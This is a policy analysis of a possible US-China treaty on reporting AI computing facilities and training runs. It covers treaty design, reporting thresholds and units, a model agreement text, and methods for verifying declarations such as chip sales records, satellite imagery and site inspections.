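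Reporting treaties avoid only part of this difficulty. Coe and Vaynman treat voluntary reports as a form of openness, since a rival may infer more from them than the sender intended. However, the parties have less need to catch every violation. A government that has stopped training its best models could lose a great deal if the other side cheats, but one that has only shared a list of its data centres loses little if the other list is false, so it can accept weaker checks.

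### Many parties or demanding terms

The economist Scott Barrett attributes weak treaties to the number of countries that must join. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, he predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would have either many signatories that promised very little or a few that promised a lot. He calls these "broad but shallow" and "narrow but deep" treaties. "Narrow" here means having few members, not covering few subjects.

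A shallow treaty can still be the better choice. Ten countries that each cut pollution by 2 units achieve more than three that each cut it by 5. Barrett (2002) showed that countries will often do better with a treaty that all of them join, under a slightly weaker assumption about rational behaviour than economists normally make.

In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett (2015) asked whether 195 states had agreed to the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change only because it required so little of them. Each state chose its own pledge, so the agreement needed no outside enforcement. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had studied this kind of negotiation in laboratory experiments, where groups set goals that were too weak, pledged less than the goals required, and then contributed less than they had pledged.

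Drafters may be able to soften the trade-off between how many states join a treaty and how much it requires of them. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, found that for many problems this trade-off comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same level of policy. A compute treaty could let some parties declare all their sites and others declare only civilian ones, although parties would learn less from the shorter lists.

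Barrett's work is more relevant to a G20 agreement such as the proposed Manchester Compact than to a treaty between the United States and China. Those two countries have most of the relevant computing power, so it matters less how many others join. Rivalry is a bigger problem for them than free-riding, and Coe and Vaynman's theory deals with rivalry more directly.

### American and Chinese motives

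US officials have said that they want to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. They also want to preserve the American lead, which Bessent in May called "of utmost importance" and described as the reason Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The US kept chip export controls out of the alert system that Bessent proposed in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). A narrow channel suits these aims because it lets Washington receive warnings without relaxing its controls or slowing its companies.

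Chinese officials speak of keeping AI "secure and controllable". According to Xiao, Xi used these words in Shanghai in July and also called for early warning and emergency response systems. But Xiao acknowledges that Beijing has not published a clear agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue, so outsiders have to infer much of what it wants.

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views that experts published around Trump's May visit. These views influence debate in China but are not official policy. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that cooperation should be reciprocal, open to developing countries and limited to high-risk issues, with incident reporting and early warning among the suitable subjects. Cai says China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk or compliance rules that Washington had defined alone, and that AI security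 should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open models or scientific exchange. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to add more detailed risk controls to the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons, but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

China's state broadcaster, China Central Television, took a harder line before the September talks. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, it called for distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition and wanted Washington to prove first that any rules would bind American companies. These conditions help explain why Beijing might accept a notification treaty but distrust a cap. Both sides would send warnings under a notification treaty, whereas a cap could leave China permanently behind.

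The Center for American Progress suggests that China may also be motivated by the Communist Party's core interest in staying in power, since an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The party probably sees the greatest danger in an American lab that rushes out a new model under competitive pressure. If this American reading of Chinese interests is correct, Beijing has a strong reason to want warnings from Washington. China also wants to prevent further export controls, an economist at the bank Natixis told The Straits Times, and friendly talks on AI may help keep the wider relationship calm.

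### What companies want

Companies do not sign treaties, but they hold most of the information that governments would exchange. Anthropic has endorsed "coordinated pacing" through a lawful and verifiable mechanism, and OpenAI's chief scientist has written in favour of coordinating to slow future development. The Center for American Progress notes that neither company has adopted a formal pause. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals, so it may sincerely want a limit on every company but not adopt one on its own.

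Incident reports do less harm to a company's business but expose it to legal risk. After the Hugging Face break-in, state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and Bessent held its management responsible. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence has a reason to describe an accident as minor.

Chinese companies have another reason to prefer a narrow agreement. They release most of their models openly, and the Brookings commentary warns that China would see American pressure to restrict open releases as an attempt to hold back its industry. A notification treaty would not affect these releases. Companies in either country would find inspections harder to accept than notification. Disputes over commercial confidentiality helped defeat a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, as Daley recalls.

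### Are such deals empty?

By Barrett's own definition, a failed agreement achieves little more than would have happened anyway, according to Times Higher Education's *Prisoners to me, me, me* (2003), a review of his book *Environment and Statecraft*. Sceptics can argue that the incident channel looks weak by this standard. Washington and Beijing could already telephone each other, and neither is now obliged to call. A government whose lab has caused an embarrassing accident still has the same reasons to keep quiet. VOA reported that McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship can accommodate.

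The worked example gives the sceptics some further support. The supporter signs even when the treaty has no direct benefit, so its signature does not show that the treaty is useful. The opponent's signature is better evidence, because the opponent would refuse a treaty with no direct benefit unless it wanted public credit or hoped to prevent restrictions.

Defenders of a narrow treaty can answer that even willing governments need to coordinate. They may want to warn each other but have no agreed office to call, no common list of events to report, and no way to tell whether a message is genuine. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that a channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the parties protect sensitive information. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation.

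The Brookings commentary offers as a model the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. Each leader favoured human control for his own reasons, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. This partly supports the sceptics, because it suggests that the statement did not change either government's policy.

The defence is stronger for notification treaties in general than for the US-China channel, which still has no published triggers or named offices.

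### What a restriction treaty would need

If the treaty in the worked example imposed restrictions at once, p would be 1 and the opponent would lose 9.3 by signing. Better drafting could not make up for that loss. The opponent would have to change its mind about restrictions, perhaps because it came to believe that its rival would stop too, or that a lead was too dangerous to be worth having. Daley observes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

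Each side would also have to detect cheating early enough to respond. If inspectors discover a banned training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the other side has already lost the protection the treaty was supposed to provide. The inspections would also have to be limited enough not to expose military secrets.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a technical system that might help, in which a special processor on each AI device would produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done or would do. Governments would have to trust the design, defend it against tampering and install it on the relevant chips. This would require an international body, continuous oversight of the factories, and a registry of chip plants, chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would search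 for secret stockpiles, and states would deter violations by threatening retaliation. Aarne and Petrie believe governments could expand a basic version fairly quickly, but that a very high degree of assurance would take longer. A government can join a notification treaty before any of this exists, and can leave without losing much if the warnings turn out to be useless.

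## What would a compute reporting agreement have to specify?

A compute reporting agreement has to specify what governments will count, in what unit and above what threshold. It also has to specify when governments report, who receives the reports and who else may read them. It needs rules for military sites, compute that companies rent abroad, and later changes to the threshold. Drafters can take wording for many of these clauses from existing domestic laws and draft treaties.

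### What to count

Governments could count chips, data centres, power capacity or training runs. Chips are the most direct measure of what a country could do with AI. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, according to treaty notes on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, so governments could compare declared stocks with the output of a few factories. But a large training run needs chips that work together, and a national total does not show whether the chips are in one data centre or spread across many offices.

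A list of data centres fills that gap by showing where the large groups of chips are. But unless it gives the size of each site, it doesn't distinguish a small server hall from a giant training facility. It also leaves out chips still in a warehouse.

Power capacity is the easiest figure to compare with outside observations. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can photograph the power lines such a site needs. Ansari (2026) cautions in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Newer chips also do more calculations per watt, so a megawatt represents more compute each year.

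Reports on training runs come closest to what many governments worry about, the arrival of a much more capable model. They also depend most on the developer's honesty, because outsiders can see a building but not the size of a calculation inside it. They leave out everything a company does with a model after training it.

### Choosing a unit

A compute reporting agreement would need to measure the speed of AI chips as well as count them, because a new chip may do the work of several old ones. Parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty similarly declared the tonnage of their largest warships as well as the number. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the "H100-equivalent", a unit equal to the speed of one H100, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two.

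The agreement also has to specify the number format used to measure computing power. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If one government used the 8-bit speed and another the 16-bit speed, identical chips would look about twice as powerful in the first country. Scher and colleagues multiply a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits, which gives about the same score for either format. For training runs, they use either the total converted to 16-bit operations or the number of operations actually performed, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot lower the declared total by changing format.

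Speed is still an incomplete measure. The draft also covers any cluster with more memory than sixteen H100s, partly to stop developers from splitting a training run across many small groups of chips.

### A cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, slightly faster than an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the company achieves 40 per cent of the top speed. In 90 days of 86,400 seconds each, the cluster performs

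100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. A single training run on this cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about 29.

A facility threshold applies to the cluster's top speed, 10^20 FLOP per second, regardless of how the company uses the cluster, while a training-run threshold applies to the total computation used to train one model. The table compares a facility threshold of 10,000 of these chips with a training-run threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

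| Use of the chips over 90 days | Largest training run | Must the government report the facility? | Must it report a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site trains one model throughout | 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| One site trains three models for 28 days each | 9.7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| One site trains a model for 20 days, then runs models for 70 | 6.9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| One site only runs existing models | None | Yes | No |
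| Twenty sites of 5,000 chips train one model together | 3.1 × 10^26 | No, unless linked sites count as one | Yes |

The third and fourth rows matter more as companies move compute from training models to running them. In the third row, the cluster uses about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to run models, and none of it counts towards the training threshold. But a company can use those chips to run many copies of a model at once, or to let each copy work longer on a hard problem. A rival that received only training reports could badly underestimate what the cluster was doing.

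The two activities are also hard to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and the developer adjusts its parameters according to how well they score. Scher and colleagues count this as training but exclude methods such as prompting, which leave the parameters unchanged. A unit based on chips and time would avoid the problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of chips working for multiple months, whatever they are used for. But a report in this form would not show whether a developer was building a new model.

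### Thresholds in domestic law

The European Union has the clearest notification duty now in force. The AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The notification must include the compute estimate and the method behind it, PPC Land reported. When notifying, the developer can also argue that its model is not among the most capable, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. An international agreement could similarly let a government explain why a declared site is less important than its size suggests.

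These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the law, but not the reporting duties for the largest models (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*).

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. But the threshold only determines which developers the law covers. They must publish transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. ZwillGen (2025)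 adds that large developers must also publish a safety framework, update it every year and send the state assessments of catastrophic risk. These requirements do not include a list of chips or sites.

The closest domestic model for a list of sites is a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 under Executive Order 14110. It set the facility threshold at more than 10^20 operations per second and network links above 100 gigabits per second. The example cluster is exactly at the computing threshold, so one more chip would have put it over. The proposal covered both AI developers and owners of large clusters (Federal Register, 2024), and the order required owners to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Commerce never finalised the rule (AGORA database entry for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial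 Intelligence Models*, 2024), and Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

Ansari observes that the EU and US schemes both relied on companies' own compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Domestic regulators can demand a company's records, but a foreign government would have to rely on whatever checks the treaty gave it.

### How large is large enough to report?

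A lower threshold yields more information, but it also means more paperwork and more missed sites. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 16 H100-equivalents, less than 1/6,000 the size of the example cluster. They chose it partly because 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the full agreement's training cap. Few individuals own that many, so the rule would not affect most hobbyists.

Such a low threshold would be of little use in a treaty without a cap, because other governments learn almost nothing about a rival's strength from a university's rack of twenty chips. The list would also be hard to check. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 are probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult.

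A starting threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore suit a reporting treaty better. Intelligence agencies could probably find many omissions on their own, and a site just below the threshold, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues also suggest registering sites in tiers, first those above 100,000 H100-equivalents and then those above 10,000. Governments would get some practice on the larger sites before taking on the harder cases, though the delay might also give a dishonest government time to break up or hide its smaller clusters.

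Any facility threshold needs a rule against splitting, because an owner could otherwise put 9,000 chips in each of two neighbouring buildings and declare neither. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they share a location, work together on a task, or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second. The American order had a stricter network test, under which machines linked at 50 gigabits per second would not have counted as a cluster.

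### When to report

Yearly reports work for buildings, which change slowly, but not for training runs. A company could finish the 90-day run in the example and release the model months before its government's next report. The proposed US rule would have required quarterly reports covering the past quarter and activities planned for the next six months, so the Commerce Department would normally have heard about the run before it began.

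The EU's two-week deadline can also produce early notice, because the clock starts when the developer knows that a model will pass the threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that notification may fall due before training is complete. A company that has reserved 100,000 chips for 90 days knows before training starts that the run will pass the threshold. If the clock started only when the run passed 10^25 FLOP, the notice could arrive as late as day 17, when the run had already used nearly 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

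Advance notice reveals companies' plans to rivals as well as facts, and those plans often change. A treaty could therefore ask for a size range and a starting month instead of exact figures. Scher and colleagues propose requiring both 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moves AI chips. A narrow treaty would require only the notice.

Drafters also have to decide how to interpret a missing report. Under the US proposal, a company that fell below the threshold would have kept filing reports for seven quarters to confirm that nothing had changed. Governments could similarly file a "no change" declaration, so that nobody assumes a forgotten report means there was nothing to report.

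### Who reports to whom

Companies would have to report most of the information to their own government, which would then pass it to another government. For the first step, the US Commerce Department has relied on the Defense Production Act, including for a mandatory survey of AI developers in January 2024. The Act lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The department promised to keep companies' answers confidential, so a treaty would need a further legal basis for sharing them with a foreign government.

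Each party should also name one office to send and receive declarations. The Asia Society counts at least eight Chinese bodies with a stake in AI policy, from the internet regulator to the army, and none with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. In Washington, several agencies are competing for the lead. Without a named office, a declaration could omit a site because each ministry thought another had listed it.

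Two governments can exchange lists directly, but twenty would have to send 380 lists, so a larger group would probably want a secretariat that receives one list from each member. The secretariat would then hold every member's secrets in one place, which would make it an obvious target for spies. Publication avoids the need for a secretariat and lets researchers look for mistakes, but many governments would leave out their most sensitive sites if anyone could read the lists.

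### Confidentiality

Rivals can share locations without publishing them. Under a classified agreement included in the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic arms. A compute treaty could also adopt a safeguard that intelligence services use, the "third party rule", under which a recipient may not pass information to anyone else without permission from the agency that supplied it.

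The contents of the declarations matter at least as much as who can read them. A commentary from Fudan University objects that an American export rule would require data centre operators to disclose each site's purpose, its business model, the companies renting its capacity and even the architecture of their AI models, and that this disclosure would be largely one-way. A reciprocal treaty would make disclosure mutual, but it would also have to omit these details to meet the rest of the objection. A government can judge a rival's computing power without them.

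Journalists and outside experts cannot correct confidential lists. The parties could reduce this problem by publishing national totals and keeping the entries for individual sites secret.

### Military and classified facilities

If the treaty exempts military facilities, each government can protect its secrets, but it can also avoid declaring a commercial site by giving it a defence contract. Covering military facilities closes that loophole but may drive away the countries whose reports would be most useful. Coe and Vaynman's work on inspections suggests that a government may refuse even an agreement it likes if the information it must disclose would help an enemy attack.

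A compromise is to declare one total for all military and classified compute, without giving locations. The other side would learn roughly how large the programme was but not where to find it. The figure would be hard to check, although Scher and colleagues argue that even secret government programmes will probably have bought chips through suppliers with traceable records. A commercial data centre that also serves the armed forces needs its own rule. The simplest is to list the building and its full capacity as usual without identifying the customers.

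### Compute rented abroad

Suppose a laboratory in country A rents 50,000 chips in country B from a company based in country C. If governments report the chips on their territory, B declares them, and A appears to have less computing power than it does. If governments report the chips their companies own, C declares them, though its officials may have no power to inspect the building. If governments report the chips their companies use, A declares them, but it has to learn about a contract signed abroad. If all three report, the same chips will be counted three times.

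Territory is the best starting point because chips have only one location, and the host government can inspect them. To show who benefits from the chips, the host could also report the total capacity rented by customers from each of the other parties. Cloud companies would then have to verify their customers' identities, as Executive Order 14110 required for foreign customers. Ansari warns that a customer can divide its work among several providers or countries, so that no single provider sees the full amount. Countries outside the agreement have no duty to report, but their companies may be renting large amounts of compute from parties, and only the hosts' declarations would reveal it.

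### Changing the threshold

The growth of training runs is a reason to raise a compute threshold over time, because a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. Ansari cites an estimate that compute for the largest runs doubles about every six months, or grows tenfold in about 20 months. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because dangerous models may come to need less compute than it specifies.

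The EU's experience shows that a regulator with the power to update a threshold may not use it. The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold without new legislation, and the Act requires it to do so when technological change makes this necessary. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold by July 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). In April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to one, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the existing threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

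A treaty between rivals would be harder to update, since each may want whichever number exposes more of the other's activity. Scher and colleagues would let the head of a technical body make urgent changes that lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approves them. That would be fast, but it would give the official more power than a small reporting treaty probably needs. An automatic formula avoids repeated bargaining, though it will go wrong if growth speeds up or slows down. Each party could instead declare its 50 largest sites, whatever their size. That rule would never need a new number, but a country with 60 giant sites could leave ten out.

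### Transparency before limits

Scher and colleagues outline a plan in which the United States and China exchange information well before they accept limits. In the first of six stages, the two governments would start tracking AI hardware and make limited declarations about it. In the second, they would send each other confidential annual disclosures on the purpose, capabilities and hardware of "high-consequence AI systems", and on the locations and capacities of data centres. Model parameters and algorithms would stay secret. Each side would also give notice before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds, and other countries would begin to disclose voluntarily how many large data centres and models they had. Negotiations on a training cap would start only in the third stage.

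The second stage resembles a narrow AI treaty, but Scher and colleagues present the path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. They also leave "high-consequence" undefined. Governments would probably be less willing to disclose capabilities than buildings, because disclosing capabilities could reveal what a military system is for. Drafters who want a quick agreement could start with locations and capacities alone.

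### Would declarations give rivals a target list?

A list of the most important data centres would help a government plan sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in declared facilities partly because other countries could disable them more easily if a party broke the agreement. A government that expects its own facilities to be targeted may see this as a reason not to sign.

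The list would add little to what rivals already know about large commercial sites. Companies announce many of them, and intelligence agencies can probably locate sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But capacity figures would help an attacker decide which buildings matter most. A high reporting threshold would limit the damage, as would entries that name a town but omit floor plans, network diagrams and serial numbers.

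Defenders of declarations can also point to START I, under which two nuclear rivals disclosed the locations of weapons they had aimed at each other. The comparison is limited because missile silos, unlike ordinary data centres, are hardened against attack. The objection to declarations remains strong for small or secret sites, where a rival might learn something new. This is a good argument for reporting military compute as a single total, even though that makes the treaty shallower.

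### A model agreement

The following text is an illustration, built from the options above. No government has proposed it.

*Agreement on Reporting Large AI Computing Facilities*

1. Each government will declare every site on its territory that holds AI chips with a combined speed of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. Sites that train or run a model together count as one.
2. For each site, it will give the operator, the nearest town, the computing capacity and the power capacity. It need not disclose customers, floor plans, serial numbers or model designs.
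3. It will declare any training run on its territory that will use more than 10^26 FLOP, with an estimate of the total and the method behind it. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total.
4. It will send its first declaration within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and a new one every year, even if nothing has changed. It will report a new site within two weeks of opening, and a training run within two weeks of learning that the run will pass the threshold.
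5. It will name one office to send and receive declarations, and will pass any law it needs to obtain the information from companies.
6. No government will publish another's declaration or share it with a third country without permission. Each will publish its own national total.
7. Articles 1 to 3 do not apply to military and classified sites. Each government will declare their combined capacity as one figure.
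8. The government of the country where the chips are located will declare them. It will also state the total capacity that customers from each other country rent.
9. Experts from every party will review the thresholds each year. A new threshold applies once all parties accept it, and the old one remains in force until then.
10. A government that doubts a declaration may ask for an explanation, and the other will reply within ten days. Annexes set out methods of checking, review and withdrawal.
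11. Nothing in this agreement limits the chips a country may have or the models it may train.

Under this text, the government would declare the example cluster at about 101,000 H100-equivalents and report the 90-day run soon after the company committed to it. If the company switched the cluster from training to running models, the site would stay on the list, but other governments would not learn of the change. Article 7 leaves the largest gap, because a government could train its most powerful model on military chips and report only a capacity figure unchanged from the year before.

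## How could reported compute be checked?

Governments could check most entries on a list of large data centres with existing methods, but it would be much harder to show that the list leaves nothing out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, separates the task of checking that a declaration is correct, meaning that what it states is true, from the task of checking that it is complete, meaning that it omits nothing the agreement covers. Baker and colleagues start from the same distinction for AI.

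Suppose a government declares 50 sites. If one of them holds 30,000 chips and the government declared only 20,000, the declaration is incorrect. If there is a 51st site, the declaration is incomplete. Inspectors can discover the wrong number by visiting the declared site, but they have no address for the undeclared one. A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever method is harder to catch, so Baker and colleagues judge a system of checks by its weakest part.

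### Where the chips are and what they do

A reporting treaty needs less checking than a cap on training. Governments checking a list of facilities have to find out where the chips are and roughly how many each site holds. To enforce a training cap, they would also have to find out what the chips had been calculating. One way to do this is compute accounting, in which inspectors work out how many chip-hours a site had available and check that its declared work used nearly all of them.

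The cluster of 100,000 chips in the previous section can provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40 per cent of top speed, each chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. If the operator can account for only 146 million chip-hours, the other 70 million would be enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. To confirm the declared work, inspectors might have to re-run samples of it on computers that both sides trust, using the operator's own code and model parameters. An honest operator with inefficient software could fail the test, because its work would take more chip-hours than the inspectors expected.

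A list of facilities avoids most of this. Baker and colleagues say it is also less sensitive, because a rival can profit directly from a stolen model but not from a description of a building.

This advantage disappears if the cap limits how many chips a country may own, because inspectors would need the same checks as for a list of facilities. It also shrinks if the treaty covers training runs, as Article 3 of the model agreement does. Other governments can check whether a declared run is plausible for the size of the site, but without evidence of how the chips were used, they cannot show that every run was declared.

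### Sales and production records

The best evidence of whether compute reports are complete comes from tracking chips. Searching for data centres is less useful because most do not house AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, because fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones. For chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would have national authorities collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. International inspectors could then check samples of these records.

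Suppose sales records show that a country has received 1,000,000 chips. It declares 900,000 at large sites, estimates that 70,000 are at sites below the reporting threshold, and says it has scrapped 10,000. That leaves 20,000 unexplained. If the records could be wrong by 5 per cent, or 50,000 chips, the gap may be an error. But the 20,000 chips could also be at an undeclared site, and that is twice the reporting threshold of 10,000. Sales records can therefore limit how much a government could hide, but they can rarely show that it has hidden nothing. The comparison also needs an estimate of the chips at small sites. The model agreement does not request one, but drafters could easily add this.

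Ansari considers customs data usable now and rates a registry with an identifier for each chip as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Registering the millions of chips already in use would be the hardest part. The records would reveal who buys chips and how many, possibly including military buyers, so governments may prefer to show inspectors only samples of the records.

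If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls that search the part of verification most likely to fail, because every other check concerns chips that inspectors already know about.

### Satellite images and electricity

Satellites can look for undeclared sites without the other government's permission. Large data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. This fits the model agreement's threshold well, but the figure is based on a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies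 may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

Images can confirm that a declared site exists and roughly how big it is, but they cannot show which chips are inside. Electricity readings can help with that. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a site that declares 20,000 should draw about 26 megawatts. A reading of 40 megawatts would need an explanation, though it might be an innocent one, since many sites mix old chips with new ones or run ordinary servers alongside AI chips.

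Power monitoring is less useful for finding undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use large, steady amounts of power. Ansari rates power monitoring as usable now for coarse detection, but found no published study of how often it would misclassify other work as AI training.

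Satellite images show only what is visible from above. Electricity records reveal more because they show how busy a site is, but a foreign government would normally need the power company's cooperation to get them.

### Site visits

Site visits are the most direct way to check a declaration. Inspectors can count the chips in a random sample of server racks and compare their identifiers with the declared ones. They can also compare a new building with its plans, as the IAEA does to check nuclear plants for hidden rooms.

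Suppose a party declares 50 sites, 5 of them wrongly, and inspectors visit 10 at random. Assume that they always notice an error at a site they visit. The chance that the first site is correct is 45/50. If it is, the chance for the next is 44/49, and so on. The chance that all ten are correct is

45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41 ≈ 0.31

so the inspectors have about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

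| Sites visited, out of 50 | Chance of finding an error if 5 sites are wrong | Chance if 1 site is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 10% |
| 10 | 69% | 20% |
| 15 | 85% | 30% |
| 20 | 93% | 40% |
| 30 | 99% | 60% |

A few visits are enough to discourage widespread misreporting, but a government that misreports compute at one important site has a good chance of going undetected. Inspectors can improve their chances by visiting the largest sites every year and choosing among the rest at random. If the five errors remain and inspectors draw a new sample of ten the next year, the chance of finding at least one rises to 90 per cent over the two years. If inspectors overlook 20 per cent of the errors at the sites they visit, the chance for a single year falls from 69 to 59 per cent.

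None of these figures apply to undeclared sites. Inspectors draw their sample from the list, so a site missing from it has no chance of selection. They could visit all 50 sites, find every entry correct, and still know nothing about a 51st. To reach that site, they would need the right to visit places not on the list and evidence of its location from another source.

Visits expose more than most other methods, including a building's layout, security and equipment, so governments fear that inspections will help an attacker. Escorts and agreed routes reduce this risk, and it may be acceptable for ordinary commercial data centres. For military sites, the model agreement gives only a total, so inspectors would have no addresses to visit.

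### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal false entries and unreported sites. Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the builders, suppliers and maintenance workers who would know about a data centre.

Under one proposal, companies would regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the inspecting side, where they could compare parts of the declaration with what they know. If everyone stays for the same length of time, the employer cannot tell who reported something. Governments could start such a programme quickly because it requires no new technology. However, a government could weaken the check by giving sensitive work to a small, loyal group, and companies may have fewer employees able to check the declaration as AI takes over more engineering.

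Interviews with employees could also reveal information that the treaty does not cover, such as how a model works. The parties could limit this risk by agreeing in advance which questions inspectors may ask.

### Devices on or near the chips

A chip could help prove its location. Servers at known places would send it a message, and the chip would return a reply signed with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check exposes little because it reveals only a chip's general location, but its reliability depends on how well the secret key is protected.

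Other devices would measure each server's power use or record the data that passes between chips. They mainly show what the chips are doing, so a treaty on facilities could work without them. They are also at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models whether a power meter could reveal undeclared training. Devices that read network traffic come closest to exposing a company's most valuable secrets, its code and model parameters. Both sides would have to examine the devices to make sure they were not also tools for spying or sabotage.

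### How the surveys rate these methods

Scher and Thiergart rate a method "high" if they know of no major technical obstacle to it, and they also give the time needed to design and introduce each method. They have low confidence in most of these ratings, which assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how developed they are.

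| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip registry | Registry: high, under 1 year | Trade data usable now; registry near-term | A main method, though chips already in use are a challenge |
| Satellite images | High, under 1 year | No separate rating | Supplementary only |
| Electricity | Difficult at sites with mixed equipment | Usable now for coarse detection | Meters that check use have unsolved problems |
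| Site visits | Counting chips: high, under 1 year | Usable now | Supplementary only, for finding hidden sites |
| Whistleblowers | High, under 1 year | Outside the survey | Ready, but effectiveness unclear |
| Location checks by chips | High, 2–4 years | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions need research | Chip security has severe, unsolved problems |

Site visits work well for checking declared sites, which are the sites covered by Scher and Thiergart's rating of visits for counting chips. Baker and colleagues call visits supplementary for finding hidden sites. The two assessments seem to disagree mostly because they cover different uses of visits.

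Experts consulted for the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief that does not represent the UN's position, disagreed widely about the prospects for chip hardware that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Part of the difference may come from how hard each expert expects a state to try to cheat. Scher and Thiergart assume a state that might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Ansari argues that hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later.

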